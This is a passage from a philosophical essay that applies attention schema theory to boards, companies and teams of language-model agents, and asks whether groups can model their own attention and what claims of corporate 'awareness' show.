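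An agenda helps direct a board's attention, but directing attention isn't the same as modeling it. The chairman has a model if he expects early items to overrun and knows that safety will get 8 minutes if it comes last. He can then move it earlier. But that model is his, and the company loses it when he retires. The company would have a stronger claim to its own model if the secretary's office recorded past overruns and used them to forecast how long items would take and reorder every agenda, whoever was in the chair.

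A scheduler is a program that decides which job a computer runs next, or which agent in a team gets tokens. A good one forecasts that a three-hour job will delay five shorter ones and rearranges the queue. It works automatically, so it meets Graziano's requirement better than any committee does. But its forecasts normally cover when jobs will finish, not how their order will affect the company's decisions. Its data are also too literal to meet the last condition on Graziano's list. A scheduler with a language interface could report that job 14 has 30 per cent of the processors until noon, but nothing in its data would lead it to claim a mental grasp of the job.

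Orchestrators may come closest overall to giving a group a model of its own attention. Suppose the lead agent in the team researching the migraine drug writes: "The reports on benefits already fill most of my context window. One more will leave no room for the trials in children, and our answer will then cover adults only. Start the search on children now." The lead agent describes the state of the team's attention, predicts how it will shift and how that will affect the team's conclusion, and changes what happens next. But the note is an explicit thought produced by one member. If the other agents never use it, it is better to call it the lead agent's model of the team than the team's model of itself.

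Normandale and colleagues suggest a test for single models that developers could adapt here. Researchers would look for an internal variable that seems to represent the system itself, disturb it, and check whether the system's priorities and reports both change in predictable ways. In the migraine team, developers could alter the ledger to show the benefits reports taking up a tenth of the space they actually occupy. If the team then commissions more work on benefits and reports that it has hardly begun them, the ledger guides both its attention and its account of its attention. If only the account changes, the ledger plays no part in controlling the team's attention. The developers could then replace the lead agent with a different model and check whether the new agent uses the ledger in the same way.

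### Do members' models add up?

People track one another's attention well. Graziano describes experiments in which participants looked at a picture of a face staring at an object. Their visual systems produced a faint motion signal running from the face to the object, although nothing was moving and they didn't notice the signal. The signal disappeared when they believed the person in the picture was blindfolded or attending to something else. He thinks such signals help people see quickly who is attending to what.

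A director can use this ability to notice that the chairman is looking at the clock. It helps her much less with the company's attention, which depends on budgets, timetables and reporting lines. Even if each of ten directors knew exactly what the other nine were thinking about, they could all fail to foresee that the scandal will take 45 per cent of management time, because that depends on a gradual shift that none of them is attending to.

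Research on artificial agents also suggests that teams can coordinate without a model of the team. Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, built agents that each keep separate representations of their own and others' beliefs and goals. In simulations, the agents avoided collisions and foraged for food without a shared model of the task or explicit communication. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (2025), agents choose actions by directly using their teammates' internal representations, which give them information about what their teammates will do. The design includes no model of anyone's attention.

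Logicians have stated more exactly what it would mean for an agent to know its own attention. *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)* (2025) includes two optional principles, which it calls attention introspection. In symbols, they are

A_iφ → B_iA_iφ and ¬A_iφ → B_i¬A_iφ,

where A_iφ means that agent i attends to φ and B_i means that agent i believes what follows. An agent that satisfies both principles always believes that it is attending to whatever it attends to, and that it is not attending to whatever it ignores. The logic also covers reasoning about others. In one example, an AI agent correctly infers that a woman called Ann has overlooked part of a CV.

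Both principles apply to one agent at a time, so a company can break them even if all its members satisfy them. The bank's loan officers may each know that they are studying property loans, while nobody represents that the bank as a whole is neglecting property. The second principle is especially demanding for a group, because it requires a belief about everything the group neglects. It is too strong for people as well, since someone who misses a gorilla in a video has no opinion about whether she is attending to it.

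Members' models can still contribute to a group schema if a procedure combines them. Suppose the board asks three managers how much of next month's time the scandal will take up if the board assigns it 15 per cent. They answer 22, 26 and 42 per cent. The planning office uses the average, 30 per cent, to set the assignment. None of the managers believes that figure, but it predicts the company's attention and helps to control it. If the office does this every month while managers come and go, the forecast is more plausibly the company's than any manager's. Most companies have no such procedure, so what their members know about the company's focus stays divided among them.

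### What "the company is aware of the issue" shows

After a data leak, a spokesman says the company is aware of the issue. Graziano's theory is useful for interpreting this sentence because it mainly explains why systems claim to be aware. He begins from the principle that "Information that comes out of a brain must have been in that brain." A person who claims to have experiences must therefore contain information that depicts her, accurately or not, as having them. An investigator can likewise ask which information produced the spokesman's sentence.

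When a spokesman says that the company is aware of a leak, the sentence may come from a lawyer's template, like a recording played by a phone. It may also rest on an entry in the complaints register, in which case information about the leak has reached the company and staff can act on it. Graziano and Webb call this objective awareness, and they say a laptop has it of whatever someone types. Finally, the sentence may rest on a model of the company's attention. The spokesman could then answer further questions, for example by saying that the leak is taking up half of the security team, that the company has postponed an update because of it, and that a second leak would delay the update until spring. An investigator learns more from these answers than from the word "aware".

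Good answers of this sort are a problem for the idea that the company has an attention schema like a person's. Graziano's robot describes its hold on the apple as non-physical because its model leaves out the machinery. The spokesman can describe the machinery, including the number of engineers, their budget and the email that first reported the leak. If someone asked him what the company's awareness consists of, he could point to these things and find nothing left to explain. The company's model may be good enough for control without leading the company to claim awareness in Graziano's sense.

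The word might come from the spokesman. According to *The Attention Schema Theory*, people apply their construct of awareness to other people, pets, inanimate objects and even empty spaces, so they could easily apply it to an employer. The sentence would then combine information about what the company is doing, which may come from the company's records, with information about what awareness is, which comes from the spokesman's own brain. A listener who found the sentence convincing would be using her own schema. On this account, people would talk about aware companies whether or not any company had a model of its own attention.

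A team of language-model agents may likewise use the word "aware" only because people do, so developers would learn more by disturbing the ledger than by asking the team whether it is aware.

### The illusionist reading

On one reading of the theory, the question of whether a group with an attention schema really has experiences rests on a mistake. Graziano and Webb write that "Awareness is not generated." The brain constructs a description of attention, and what it describes doesn't exist in the form described. Such views are called illusionist, and Chandaria and colleagues count attention schema theory among them.

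Graziano is uneasy with the label. In *The Attention Schema Theory* he says that the brain doesn't experience an illusion, because it doesn't subjectively experience anything. It holds simplified information that describes it as having an experience. *Toward a standard model of consciousness* (Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues, 2019) separates two meanings of "consciousness". I-consciousness is the selection and enhancement of information in the brain, and it really exists. M-consciousness is the mysterious extra essence that people believe accompanies that information. On this view, m-consciousness is the brain's rough model of i-consciousness, and it is inaccurate but useful, like a city map that shows streets as coloured lines on a flat page but still helps people find their way.

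The main objection to attention schema theory is that it explains why people talk about experience but not why they have it. Chandaria and colleagues ask whether the mechanism could ever reach "phenomenal feel itself". Defenders reply that this feel is what the model depicts. Graziano adds that "I know I have experiences because I can feel them" is circular, since a system with the right information would say the same thing and be just as certain.

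A critic can accept all this and still resist the conclusion. Information in the brain also explains why people believe there is an apple in front of them, and usually the apple is real. Graziano grants that his principle about information leaves open whether people have the feelings they claim, so he relies on a further principle, that the brain's models are never accurate. But an inaccurate model can depict something real, as he accepts when he compares the schema to a police sketch, which depicts a real suspect despite being flat and made of graphite. Graziano thinks the schema depicts attention, while the critic thinks it depicts experience, imperfectly. None of the network experiments can decide between these views, because they measured learning, accuracy and reward.

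Suppose an investigator has established what a company selects, what model it keeps of its selection, and why its spokesman describes it as aware. If the illusionist reading is right, she has finished, and she needn't ask whether the company also has feelings, because that question would be misplaced even for a person. If the critic is right, an attention schema can at most raise the probability that the company has experiences, as Butlin and colleagues assume in their indicator method.

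On the illusionist reading, people would lack m-consciousness too, so lacking it would not separate companies from people. The difference would be that a person's brain depicts her as having m-consciousness, while a company's records depict engineers, hours and budgets. If a company selects matters and makes them widely available, it could then have something like i-consciousness without believing that it is conscious.

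Normandale and colleagues think critics often misunderstand the word "illusory". In their view, a theory is illusory if it implies that experience lacks the properties philosophers have attributed to it, such as being private, impossible to put into words and free from error. They propose revising these properties, so that experience is informational, refers to itself and varies with context. They don't claim that a system with a model of its own attention must have experiences. But if experience doesn't have to be private, the fact that anyone with permission can read a company's records wouldn't count against the company having experiences.
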